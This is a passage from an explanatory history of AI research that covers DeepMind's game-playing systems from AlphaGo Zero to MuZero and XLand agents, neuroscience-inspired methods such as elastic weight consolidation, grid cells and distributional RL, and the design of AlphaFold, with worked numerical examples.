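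Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to imitate human experts. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day. Another of their programs, AlphaGo Master, used the same design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. Human games were unnecessary for superhuman Go, and they may have held the earlier programs back a little.

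### AlphaZero: one algorithm for three games

AlphaGo Zero still had some knowledge of Go built in. For example, rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change who is winning, so the program turned each training position into eight. That doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward. AlphaZero dropped such tricks and used almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

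The network takes in a position and returns $p$, a probability for each move, and $v$, the expected result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). To choose a move, AlphaZero runs hundreds of simulations. Each starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result so far of simulations through that move, $P$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much to explore. The second term is a bonus for high-probability moves that the search has rarely tried.

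Take a position with three moves after 16 simulations, with $c_{\text{puct}}=1$. The square root of 16 is 4, so the scores are:

| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | Bonus | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 4/11 = 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.20 | **0.40** |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.20 | 0.10 |

The next simulation tries B. It follows the tree by the same rule until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, which the network then evaluates. Suppose the value is −0.4 from the point of view of the player choosing between A, B and C. B's average falls to $(5 \times 0.20 - 0.4)/6 = 0.10$ and its count rises to 6. B's total is now about 0.28, compared with 0.32 for A, so the following simulation tries A.

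The search ends with a count of visits to each move, and those counts become training data. Suppose deeper simulations end up favouring B after all, and the final counts from 800 simulations are 200, 560 and 40. As shares, these are $\pi=(0.25, 0.70, 0.05)$. Training reduces the loss

$$l=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the actual result of the game. If the network had predicted $v=0.2$ and the player went on to win, the first term is $(1-0.2)^2=0.64$. The second term is about 1.09 and would fall to 0.75, its minimum, if the network's probabilities matched the search exactly. The last term discourages large weights.

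AlphaGo Zero's network learns to predict, without searching, the moves that the search took 800 simulations to find. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate. Search still improves play after training. The version trained for 40 days had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but 3,055 when it simply played the network's most probable move.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours and 24 million games of shogi in 12 hours. It generated the games on 5,000 TPUs, Google's specialised chips. A person playing one game of chess an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years to play 44 million.

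AlphaZero's first match against the leading chess program, Stockfish, had only 100 games, at a fixed minute per move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues repeated the test in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), with 1,000 games and three hours per player plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat a newer Stockfish and a version with a strong library of openings. It won 91% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero, even without using the board's rotational symmetry. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so its advantage came from better choices of which positions to examine.

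### MuZero: a learned model instead of the rules

AlphaZero's search relied on a perfect simulator. When it considered a move, a program containing the rules worked out the resulting position. Most real problems have no such program. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with a world model, a learned predictor of how the environment will change. MuZero has three parts:

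- A representation function turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
- A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- A prediction function takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search runs entirely on hidden states. During training, MuZero runs its model through five consecutive actions from real play and adjusts all three functions so that the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities match the results of the play and the search. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board, and it can omit background details on an Atari screen that never affect the score.

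MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its median human-normalized score across 57 Atari games was 2,041%, a record. MuZero also seems to have depended much less on starting positions than DQN did. When games started from positions taken from human play, its Alien score fell by only about 4%, although its Boxing score fell from a perfect 100 to 56.6.

Planning with MuZero's learned model helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, performance kept improving with searches up to 100 times longer than in training. In Atari, the gains stopped at about 100 simulations per move, and MuZero played well even with one. Search still helped during Atari training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the agent on Ms. Pacman using Q-learning instead of search, but kept the network size and amount of training the same, it learned more slowly and finished with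 a much lower score.

MuZero still scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. A model of the consequences of actions is little help if the agent has never seen an action lead to a reward.

### Why this looked like progress towards generality

Over four years DeepMind had removed human games, then most of the design work specific to Go, then the simulator, and performance had held steady or improved each time. This was a surprising result for anyone who thought general intelligence required programmers to put in human knowledge by hand. Silver and colleagues called AlphaZero a step towards a system that can learn to master any game. Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped MuZero would open the way to real-world problems with no perfect simulator. These results help explain why Silver went on to co-write "Reward is enough".

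*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of the algorithm, which, unlike Deep Blue, would need no redesign if the rules of chess changed. People would only have to supply the new rules and retrain it.

DeepMind did, however, train a separate AlphaZero network for each game. The chess network could not output shogi moves because its 4,672 outputs all represented chess moves, while the shogi network had 11,259 outputs. MuZero also used a separate network for each Atari game. The first test for a route to AGI is whether one system gains breadth, and these programs gained almost none. They also provide no evidence of transfer between games, since every network started from random weights and trained on only one game.

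MuZero also needed a great deal of practice. Its record Atari scores took 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of continuous play. MuZero Reanalyze, a version that learned from less data, reached a median score of 731% with 200 million frames. That was about 38 days of play, the same as DQN had needed but still far more than the human tester's two hours. MuZero Reanalyze needed fewer frames because it went back over old play with its latest network and searched again for better moves.

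Games allow a great deal of practice because a program can run thousands of copies at once, restart after every loss and damage nothing. They also supply an undisputed score. A delivery robot has none of these advantages. It can be damaged in a fall, which limits how much it can learn by trial and error, and someone has to decide how heavily to penalize a rude delivery. MuZero only partly solves this problem. It doesn't need a simulator to plan, but for board games it used 1,000 TPUs to generate practice games, and those games still ran on a program that enforced the rules.

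### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

Board games and Atari also leave out much of what makes real decisions hard. In Go, players take turns and can see the whole board. In the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, players act at the same time, see only part of the map and make thousands of decisions before anyone wins. RL systems reached the level of top human players in both games in 2019, mostly because they were trained at a larger scale.

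DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human StarCraft II players. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which had started from nothing, AlphaStar first learned to imitate recordings of human games, because random play in StarCraft rarely produces a sensible strategy. It then trained for 44 days against a league of other agents, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. DeepMind meant the league to prevent the narrow style of play that Tesauro had seen as a risk of self-play. Even so, it trained a separate main agent for each of the game's three playable races.

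OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, through ten months of self-play, which OpenAI said amounted to about 45,000 years of play. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, and it then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. Those matches used only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI developed "surgery", a way to preserve a trained network's skill when its design or the game changed. Dota's publisher regularly updates the game, and OpenAI did not want to restart training each time. Surgery worked, but engineers had to fit the old network to the new version and then train it further, whereas a human professional reads the list of changes and adjusts within days.

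### XLand and the Adaptive Agent

An agent trained on one game may learn only that game, so DeepMind tried training agents on a very large number of games in XLand, a simulated 3D world that can generate its own landscapes, objects and rules. An agent's goal might be to hold a certain cube or keep an opponent in sight. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes training populations of agents in successive generations, with each generation first learning from the best agent in the previous one. The final generation had trained on 3.4 million different tasks.

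DeepMind then tested the agents on tasks it had kept out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents earned some reward on every test task that a human could solve, without further training. This was real transfer, which earlier game-playing systems had not shown, but earning some reward is a low bar. The main measure compared agents with the best scores of other agents, and DeepMind revised it as training went on, so it doesn't show how the agents would rank against people.

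The Adaptive Agent (AdA), from 2023, faced a more demanding test because it had to work out new rules for itself. In its version of XLand, for instance, touching two objects together might turn them into a third, and the agent could find this out only by trying. AdA got several attempts at each task, during which its weights stayed fixed and it adapted by using attention over a memory of earlier events. It had learned how to experiment because training rewarded it for doing well across many such tasks.

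*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares AdA with human players on 30 new hand-written tasks. Both improved with more attempts. On most tasks, AdA's score rose at least as steeply as the human players' scores, especially over the first few attempts. This answers part of the complaint about practice, because it shows that an RL agent could learn something new in minutes after enough training. AdA first needed an enormous amount of simulated experience, but this isn't a decisive objection, since people also arrive with years of experience.

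A more serious limitation is that the new tasks were similar to the training tasks. All 30 used the same simulator, controls and kinds of objects. The result shows that RL can produce quick learning within a family of tasks when designers can generate the family automatically. It gives no reason to expect AdA to play Montezuma's Revenge or read a street sign. Getting that breadth with the same method would require a simulator containing street signs and everything else that people deal with. DeepMind's Gato, in 2022, instead got its breadth by imitating recorded examples from many sources.

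## 2016–2020: What neuroscience gave to AI

While DeepMind was building AlphaGo and its successors, some of its researchers thought AI still had a lot to learn from the brain. Hassabis and colleagues argued in their 2017 review that the brain is the only design known to produce general intelligence, so studying it could help in two ways. It could inspire new algorithms, because a mechanism critical to some ability in animals is a good candidate for a machine. It could also validate existing algorithms by showing which ones deserved more work.

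Hassabis and colleagues wanted the brain's algorithms, not its circuits. To explain why, they cited the neuroscientist David Marr, who had distinguished three levels for describing a brain: the goal of a computation, the procedure that reaches it, and the physical parts that carry it out. An abacus and a calculator can both add by carrying digits, though one uses beads and the other transistors. Hassabis and colleagues focused on the goal and the procedure, and treated biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement".

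That is sensible engineering, but it makes the argument harder to test, because a loose resemblance to the brain can be counted as a success. The dates of the findings and methods help. A biological finding that inspired a method should have come before it and shaped its design, while a finding that validated an existing method should have affected what engineers did next.

### Elastic weight consolidation

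The most direct attempt at inspiration dealt with the tendency of neural networks to forget earlier skills. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its neurons grow larger and stay that way for months, even while the mouse learns other things. If experimenters selectively erase the enlarged connections, the mouse loses the skill. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, built an artificial counterpart, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After a network has learned task A, it learns task B by reducing

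$$L(w)=L_B(w)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(w_i-w^*_{A,i})^2$$

Here $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, $w^*_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of task A, and $\lambda$ sets how much task A matters relative to task B. $F_i$, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how much performance on task A depends on weight $i$. The penalty acts like a set of springs that pull the weights back toward their old values, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to task A.

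Suppose a network's output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and it has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 0) with weights of 1 and 0. The second weight did not affect that output, so $F_2=0$. The network must then learn to output 2 for the input (1, 1). Ordinary gradient descent raises both weights equally, to 1.5 and 0.5, which changes the output for (1, 0) to 1.5. With EWC, the penalty keeps $w_1$ at 1 while $w_2$ rises to 1, and both outputs are correct.

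EWC does worse when a new task requires changing weights that an earlier task depends on. Suppose a network with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ first learns to output 1 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 0.5, and then has to output 1 for (1, 0). Weights of 1 and 0 would satisfy both tasks, but $w_2$ would have to fall as $w_1$ rose, and EWC penalises each change separately. With $\lambda=1$ and half the squared error as the loss, the weights settle at 0.75 and 0.5, and both outputs are wrong.

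Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on pictures of handwritten digits, making each new task by rearranging the pixels of every picture in the same new order. Plain training on a second task ruined performance on the first. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. EWC learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors.

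They then trained a version of DQN on ten Atari games in alternating stretches, scoring each game up to a maximum of 1 point for human-level play. Without the penalty, the total stayed below 1 out of 10. With it, one network learned to play several games, whereas the original DQN used a separate network for each. It still scored less than ten separate networks would have, even though it had a separate replay memory for each game, a few weights reserved for each game, and a module that identified the game on the screen.

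Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title, confirming on small image tasks that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) calls the method promising but lists whether it applies more broadly as an open question.

Neuroscience did influence EWC, but it supplied only part of the idea. The mouse experiments suggested protecting important connections. The formula came from Bayesian statistics and treats what the network learned from task A as its prior belief when it starts task B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also cite papers from 2002 and 2013 that had used similar penalties in small models. A statistician could probably have derived EWC without knowing about the mouse experiments.

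Episodic control has a clearer biological origin. Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan argued in 2007 that an animal with little experience of its surroundings does best to repeat whatever worked in similar situations, using the hippocampus as a fast memory store. In 2016 a DeepMind team built an Atari agent on this principle. For each action, the agent stored past screens with the highest total reward that had followed, and it estimated the action's value on a new screen by averaging the values of the most similar stored screens. Hassabis and colleagues report large gains over ordinary deep RL, especially early in training, as Lengyel and Dayan had predicted.

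### Grid cells in a navigating network

Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal is at any of a set of places arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern. Researchers discovered them in 2005 in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, and shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2014. Different groups of grid cells have patterns with different spacings, and theorists proposed that an animal could use these patterns to work out the straight line to a goal.

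Suppose an animal is in a corridor, and one group of its cells repeats its firing pattern every 3 metres and another every 4. At 7 metres, the animal is 1 metre into the first pattern and 3 metres into the second. Its goal, at 9 metres, is 0 metres into the first and 1 metre into the second. The differences, allowing for wrap-around, are 2 and 2, and the only nearby displacement that fits both is 2 metres forward. The animal can work this out without ever having walked that stretch.

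*Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) tested the theory in a neural network. The network was first trained in path integration, keeping track of one's position from one's own movements. It received simulated speeds and turns, and had to predict the activity of simulated place cells, which fire at particular locations, and head-direction cells. During training, dropout randomly silenced half of the units in one layer at each step.

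Of the 512 units in that layer, 129 developed grid-like patterns that nobody had programmed. The spacings of these patterns fell into three clusters, increasing by a factor of about 1.5 from one cluster to the next, which is within the range seen in rodents. Banino and colleagues retrained the network 100 times and found similar proportions of grid-like units. No grid-like units appeared without dropout or a similar technique.

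They then connected this network to an RL agent that had to find goals in virtual mazes. When the agent reached a goal, it stored the pattern of activity there and used it as a target on later trips. It reached goals more often than both a human expert and agents without the grid network, coped with mazes larger than those in training, and took shortcuts as soon as a door opened. When the experimenters gave it the pattern from another location, it went there instead and circled the spot. Silencing the most grid-like units in the stored pattern hurt navigation more than silencing other units, which is good evidence that this agent used its grid-like units to navigate.

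The result also attracted attention for a broader reason, which was that if an ordinary network trained on the right task arrives at the brain's own solution, deep learning may be a sound approach. Earlier that year, a study by Cueva and Wei had found a less exact match with the brain. *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents*, a blog post by Banino, Kumaran and colleagues (2018) about their own work, reports that Cueva and Wei's networks formed square grids in square rooms and triangular grids in triangular rooms. Grid cells in rodents usually stay hexagonal in both.

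Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete disputed the broader claim in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022). According to *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022), they trained hundreds of networks to track position, and most formed no grid cells. Grid cells emerged only with particular settings and when the simulated place cells had a ring of suppression around their preferred locations. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that such results may owe more to choices made after the fact than to any truth about brains, and that researchers had unintentionally built the result into their models.

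Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and others replied in "When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators", arguing that existing theory already predicted which settings would produce grids. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in "Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks", had found grid cells in several other kinds of network "under a proper setting of training parameters", a result that could support either side.

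A later review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), is more favourable to the trained networks. It reports that training a network to encode position efficiently produces hexagonal grids whose axes point in different directions, and that adding path integration aligns the axes. But no trained network has reproduced the mechanism in the standard circuit models, which relies on cells that respond to both position and direction.

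Schaeffer and colleagues seem right that learning to navigate does not automatically produce the grids, and later work has mostly clarified what else is needed. None of this affects the agent's scores. DeepMind's later XLand agents are more telling for AI, because they found their way around millions of 3D tasks without a dedicated grid network.

### Meta-learning and the prefrontal cortex

In meta-learning, a system learns how to learn. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, with the roles reassigned at random at the start of each session. A player who knows this and wins once on the left machine can be 90% sure that it is the better one. A simple TD learner with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise its estimate of the left machine's payout rate only from 0.5 to 0.55.

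DeepMind's meta-RL closes that gap by training a recurrent network, which carries activity forward from one step to the next, on a long series of such sessions. RL slowly adjusts the weights until the network can use this activity to track wins and losses and respond sensibly. The experimenters can then freeze the weights, and the network will still adapt to a new session within a few plays, because slow learning in the weights has produced a second, faster learning procedure in the activity.

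Jane Wang and her colleagues proposed in 2018 that the brain does the same. In their theory, dopamine slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead involved in planning and short-term memory, and activity in that area then does the fast learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) explains how they used this idea to account for a range of puzzling findings about dopamine and the prefrontal cortex. An experiment by Hattori and colleagues, described in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), has since supported the theory. In a task where the better choice kept switching, improvement from one session to the next depended on changing connections in part of the prefrontal cortex, while adjustment within a session depended on ongoing activity there.

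It is hard to say which field influenced the other. The machine-learning version, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), came out two years before the brain theory, but it already cites a companion work by the same team on dopamine and the prefrontal cortex. Hassabis and colleagues trace learning to learn back to Harry Harlow's animal experiments of 1949, but they also offer meta-RL as an AI idea that might help neuroscience. Another team published much the same method in 2016 under the name RL², so finding it evidently did not require the prefrontal theory.

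Of these cases, meta-RL most plausibly contributed to a more general agent. The Adaptive Agent, a much larger version of the same idea, worked out the rules of new XLand games within a few attempts while its weights stayed fixed.

### Distributional RL and dopamine

Standard RL predicts the average reward. An agent about to jump a gap might earn 10 if it lands and 0 if it falls, so at even odds it predicts 5, a result that never happens. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) trained an agent to predict the probability of each possible outcome, and it achieved record scores on several Atari games. They traced the mathematics to work from the 1970s and 1980s and did not use neuroscience to justify the method.

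A simple later version, distributional TD, uses many predictors that react differently to good and bad surprises:

$$V_i \leftarrow V_i+\begin{cases}\alpha_i^{+}\,\delta_i & \text{if } \delta_i>0\\ \alpha_i^{-}\,\delta_i & \text{if } \delta_i\le 0\end{cases}$$

The error $\delta_i$ is the TD error, but each predictor $i$ has one learning rate for positive errors and another for negative ones. Suppose rewards of 0, 5 and 10 are equally likely. A predictor with equal rates settles at the average, 5. An optimistic predictor, whose learning rate is four times as high for positive errors, settles at 7.5. A pessimistic one, whose rate is four times as high for negative errors, settles at 2.5. A reward of 5 then produces a negative error in the optimistic predictor, a positive error in the pessimistic one and no error in the neutral one. Together, the predictors describe how the rewards are spread.

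Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues looked for this pattern in dopamine neurons in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020). In the classic account, every dopamine neuron signals roughly the same error. The researchers reanalysed a Harvard laboratory's recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of water at random. When the mice got 5 microlitres, a middling amount, 13 of 40 neurons fired above their resting rate and 10 fired below it.

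Noise could have produced some of that variety, so Dabney and colleagues estimated each neuron's break-even reward separately from two halves of the data. The two estimates agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.58. Neurons that responded more steeply to good surprises also tended to have higher break-even points, as the theory requires. The researchers could use the firing alone to reconstruct the approximate spread of rewards the mice had experienced. In a second experiment, smells signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 neurons, 10 responded optimistically to the 50% smell and 9 pessimistically. Chance would have produced about three such neurons in total.

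The number of neurons is small, but the theory made several specific predictions, and they all held. Earlier researchers had seen the differences between dopamine neurons but had often dismissed them as measurement error. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* later reported similar variation among single neurons in the primate cortex.

Since engineers had the algorithm first, this is a case of validation. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) wrote in a DeepMind blog post, *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, that the discovery gave them more confidence that AI research was on the right track. It is harder to find anything engineers did differently as a result. Hassabis and colleagues had argued that validation would rescue promising methods that were underperforming, but distributional RL was already beating its rivals at Atari. The finding also comes from mice, so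 it can't explain what makes human intelligence broader than a mouse's, whatever it shows about learning from reward.

### How much attention owes to the brain

Attention is the most important case for today's models, because the transformer is built around it. Hassabis and colleagues say that AI took the idea from neuroscience, "often in an unspoken way". Their main example is primate vision, which concentrates on one location or object after another rather than processing everything in view equally. Some networks of the 2010s copied this by processing an image as a series of glimpses, which saved computation and helped them ignore clutter.

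Unlike a primate's attention, which reduces processing, the attention in a transformer uses more processing to avoid missing any connection. It compares every piece of the input with every other piece at once, so 1,000 pieces require a million comparisons.

Memory provides a closer link between neuroscience and AI. In a content-addressable memory, a system retrieves an item by its resemblance to a cue, much as a few notes can bring back a song. A transformer does something similar when it matches queries to keys. Hassabis and colleagues credit neuroscience with bringing this concept into AI through John Hopfield's 1982 work, and they connect it to the 2014 translation systems that introduced attention to language processing. However, those systems addressed an engineering problem. Earlier translation networks had to compress a whole sentence into one list of numbers and struggled with long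 sentences.

Brain research therefore probably supplied the name "attention" and some of the background, but there is little sign that it supplied the transformer's design. The 2017 review, published about a month after the transformer, discusses only older kinds of attention.

### Whether AI needed neuroscience at all

A sceptic could argue that the decade's biggest advances owed little to neuroscience. AlphaZero improved through search, self-play and a great deal of computing power. Backpropagation looked biologically implausible for years, partly because it seemed to need backward connections that exactly mirror the forward ones. Engineers had already used it successfully for decades when researchers showed that random backward connections can also work. Even experience replay was older than the brain theory that DeepMind linked it to.

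In 2017, Hassabis and colleagues also predicted that ideas from neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable", and they expected planning to be one of the areas where these ideas helped most. They thought a general solution to planning would require working out how an agent could learn a rich model of its world from experience, without a designer building in the answers. MuZero did this for board games and Atari two years later. It needed no new discovery about how people imagine the future, although games are a much easier setting than the one Hassabis and colleagues had in mind.

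They answer the sceptic that useful ideas from neuroscience enter AI early, and people later forget where they came from. Convolutional networks are the best example. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex, which showed how the brain filters and pools what the eye sees. Kunihiko Fukushima turned similar ideas into a layered network in 1980, and Yann LeCun's team developed trainable versions by 1989. DQN relied on that work when it used convolutional layers to process Atari screens, whether or not anyone thought of it as neuroscience. Dropout, like TD learning, also has a link to biology, because the randomness of real neurons helped to motivate it.

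Hassabis and colleagues make a persuasive historical case, but it is a weaker guide to where to look next, because most of the clear examples are decades old and they define neuroscience broadly enough to include all of psychology. They concede that AI researchers have rarely found finished solutions in the brain and have more often found good questions. This modest claim fits EWC and episodic control well, but it doesn't show that brain research is the fastest way to a general machine. Better evidence would come from replacing the brain-inspired part of a system with an ordinary one, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether performance falls, as researchers later did with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

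## 2018–2021: AlphaFold and what it showed

After AlphaGo's success in 2016, DeepMind turned to a major problem in biology, predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular 3D shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding a single shape by experiment can take months or years. According to DeepMind's blog post *AlphaFold* (2020), biologists then knew about 180 million protein sequences but had only about 170,000 structures in their public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

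Christian Anfinsen's experiments in 1961 suggested that a protein's sequence determines its shape, so a computer should in principle be able to predict the shape from the sequence. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, explain that "protein folding" covers several different problems. Physicists want to know which forces drive the process and how it can be so fast. A chain of 100 amino acids that tried shapes at random would need about $10^{52}$ years, yet most simple proteins fold within seconds. AlphaFold addresses only the practical problem of predicting the final shape. Bouatta and colleagues liken it to a useful new laboratory technique, which delivers structures without explaining how proteins reach them.

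*De novo protein folding using statistical potentials from deep learning*, a 2018 DeepMind slide presentation by Evans, Jumper and colleagues, gives "clear goals and rich data" as DeepMind's reasons for choosing the problem. Protein structure prediction, like Go, has an enormous number of possibilities and an undisputed score. But a protein program cannot generate its own practice data as a Go program can, because only experiments can establish a new structure.

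### How the CASP contest scores a prediction

The score comes from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just worked out or soon will, but have not yet published. Teams receive the sequences and typically have three weeks to submit predictions. The hardest category, free modelling, consists of proteins with no detectable relative among the known structures.

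The main measure is the Global Distance Test (GDT). The assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that fall within a certain distance of their correct positions. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* gives the usual version, which averages the percentages for distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å). One ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.

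Suppose a prediction for a ten-amino-acid chain has errors of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.5, 3.6, 6 and 12 Å.

| Maximum error | Amino acids within it | Percentage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Å | 4 | 40 |
| 2 Å | 6 | 60 |
| 4 Å | 8 | 80 |
| 8 Å | 9 | 90 |

The GDT score is $(40+60+80+90)/4 = 67.5$. The amino acid that is 12 Å out of place can lower the score by at most 10 points, however large its error. It has much more effect on the root-mean-square error, which squares each error before averaging. The root-mean-square error is 4.5 Å for the whole chain but only 2.6 Å without that amino acid. This is why some comparisons leave out the worst 5% of each prediction.

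Bouatta and colleagues treat a GDT score of 70 as a correct overall shape, 90 as correct down to the details, and more than 95 as within the accuracy of an experiment. But CASP's co-founder John Moult informally counts about 90 as competitive with experiments.

### AlphaFold 1: from distances to a shape

In 2016 the best median score in free modelling was about 40. Prediction had begun to improve because biologists had found evidence of a protein's shape in its evolution. Related proteins in different species usually keep the same shape even when many of their amino acids differ. If a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one, a mutation that reverses one charge may disrupt the protein unless a second mutation reverses the other. Two positions that tend to change together across many species are therefore probably close together in the folded protein.

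The first AlphaFold turned these correlations into distances. Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*, trained a convolutional network, similar to those used to recognise images, on structures from the Protein Data Bank. For every pair of amino acids, it predicted a probability for each of 64 distance ranges. The program then looked for a shape that fitted the predictions by minimising a score of roughly this form:

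$$V=-\sum_{i,j}\log\frac{P(d_{ij}\mid\text{sequence and relatives})}{P(d_{ij}\mid\text{length})}+V_{\text{angles}}+V_{\text{clashes}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between amino acids $i$ and $j$ in the current shape. The fraction is the network's probability for that distance divided by the probability in a typical protein of the same length. If the network gives a distance a probability of 0.5 and the typical figure is 0.05, the pair contributes $-\log 10$, or about −2.3. If the chain bends to put the pair at a distance with a probability of 0.01, and the typical figure is still 0.05, the contribution rises to about +1.6. The last two terms favour plausible bends in the chain and penalise overlapping atoms. Gradient descent then adjusted the bends, not the network's weights, until $V$ stopped falling.

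At CASP in 2018, AlphaFold 1 produced high-accuracy structures for 24 of the 43 hardest protein sections, compared with 14 for the next best method. AlphaFold 1's median free-modelling score was 58.9. Senior and colleagues also tested which parts of $V$ mattered, using the TM-score, a measure of overall shape that runs from 0 to 1. The average score was about 0.64 with all the terms included. It fell to 0.266 without the distance term, which came from the network's predictions, and barely changed when any one of the other terms was removed.

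An obvious weakness of this design was that the network's predicted distances did not have to fit any possible shape. It could place amino acid A near B and B near C, but A far from C. Later steps had to resolve such contradictions, and the network could not learn from errors in the final shape. DeepMind largely redesigned the system for the next contest.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 uses a single network to predict atomic coordinates from a protein's amino acid sequence, so training can adjust the whole system at once. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) describes the full method.

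AlphaFold 2 first searches databases of more than two billion sequences for relatives of the target protein. Standard software aligns these in a table with one row per sequence and one column per position in the protein. AlphaFold 2 takes this table as direct input, whereas AlphaFold 1 received a statistical summary. If the archive of known protein structures includes related proteins, the network can use a few of their structures too.

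The next stage is the Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks that maintains two tables. One represents the related sequences. The other has an entry for every pair of amino acids and comes to hold something like the distances and directions between them. Attention along the rows and columns of the sequence table lets the network detect positions that change together. Each block uses the sequence table to update the pair table, and the pair table then influences which positions attend to each other in the sequence table. An estimate that two amino acids touch can therefore change how the network processes the evolutionary evidence, which can in turn strengthen or weaken the estimate.

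The triangle updates deal with the problem of contradictory distances. If A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A can't be more than 11 Å from C. The Evoformer doesn't enforce this rule. It makes the relevant information easy to combine by updating each pair from the two other sides of every triangle that contains it. Leaving out some scaling steps, one of the updates is

$$z_{ij}\leftarrow z_{ij}+f\Big(\sum_k a_{ik}\odot b_{jk}\Big)$$

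where $z_{ij}$ is the table's list of numbers for amino acids $i$ and $j$, $a_{ik}$ and $b_{jk}$ come from the entries for the other two sides, $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number, and $f$ is a learned function. The sum runs over every possible third amino acid $k$. A second kind of update uses attention for the same purpose.

The structure module then builds the 3D shape. It treats the backbone at each amino acid as a small rigid triangle with a position and an orientation. All the triangles begin at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and turns them over eight rounds. It doesn't have to keep the chain connected, so it can correct one region without moving the rest of the protein. It uses invariant point attention, which takes account of where the triangles are in space and gives the same results however the whole protein is oriented. Small networks add the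 side chains, the parts that differ from one amino acid to another, and estimate how reliable each part of the prediction is.

The whole network then runs again, up to three more times, with its previous output as an extra input. This process, which DeepMind calls recycling, lets the network refine a rough shape without adding weights.

The main training loss compares the predicted atoms with the real ones from the viewpoint of each amino acid:

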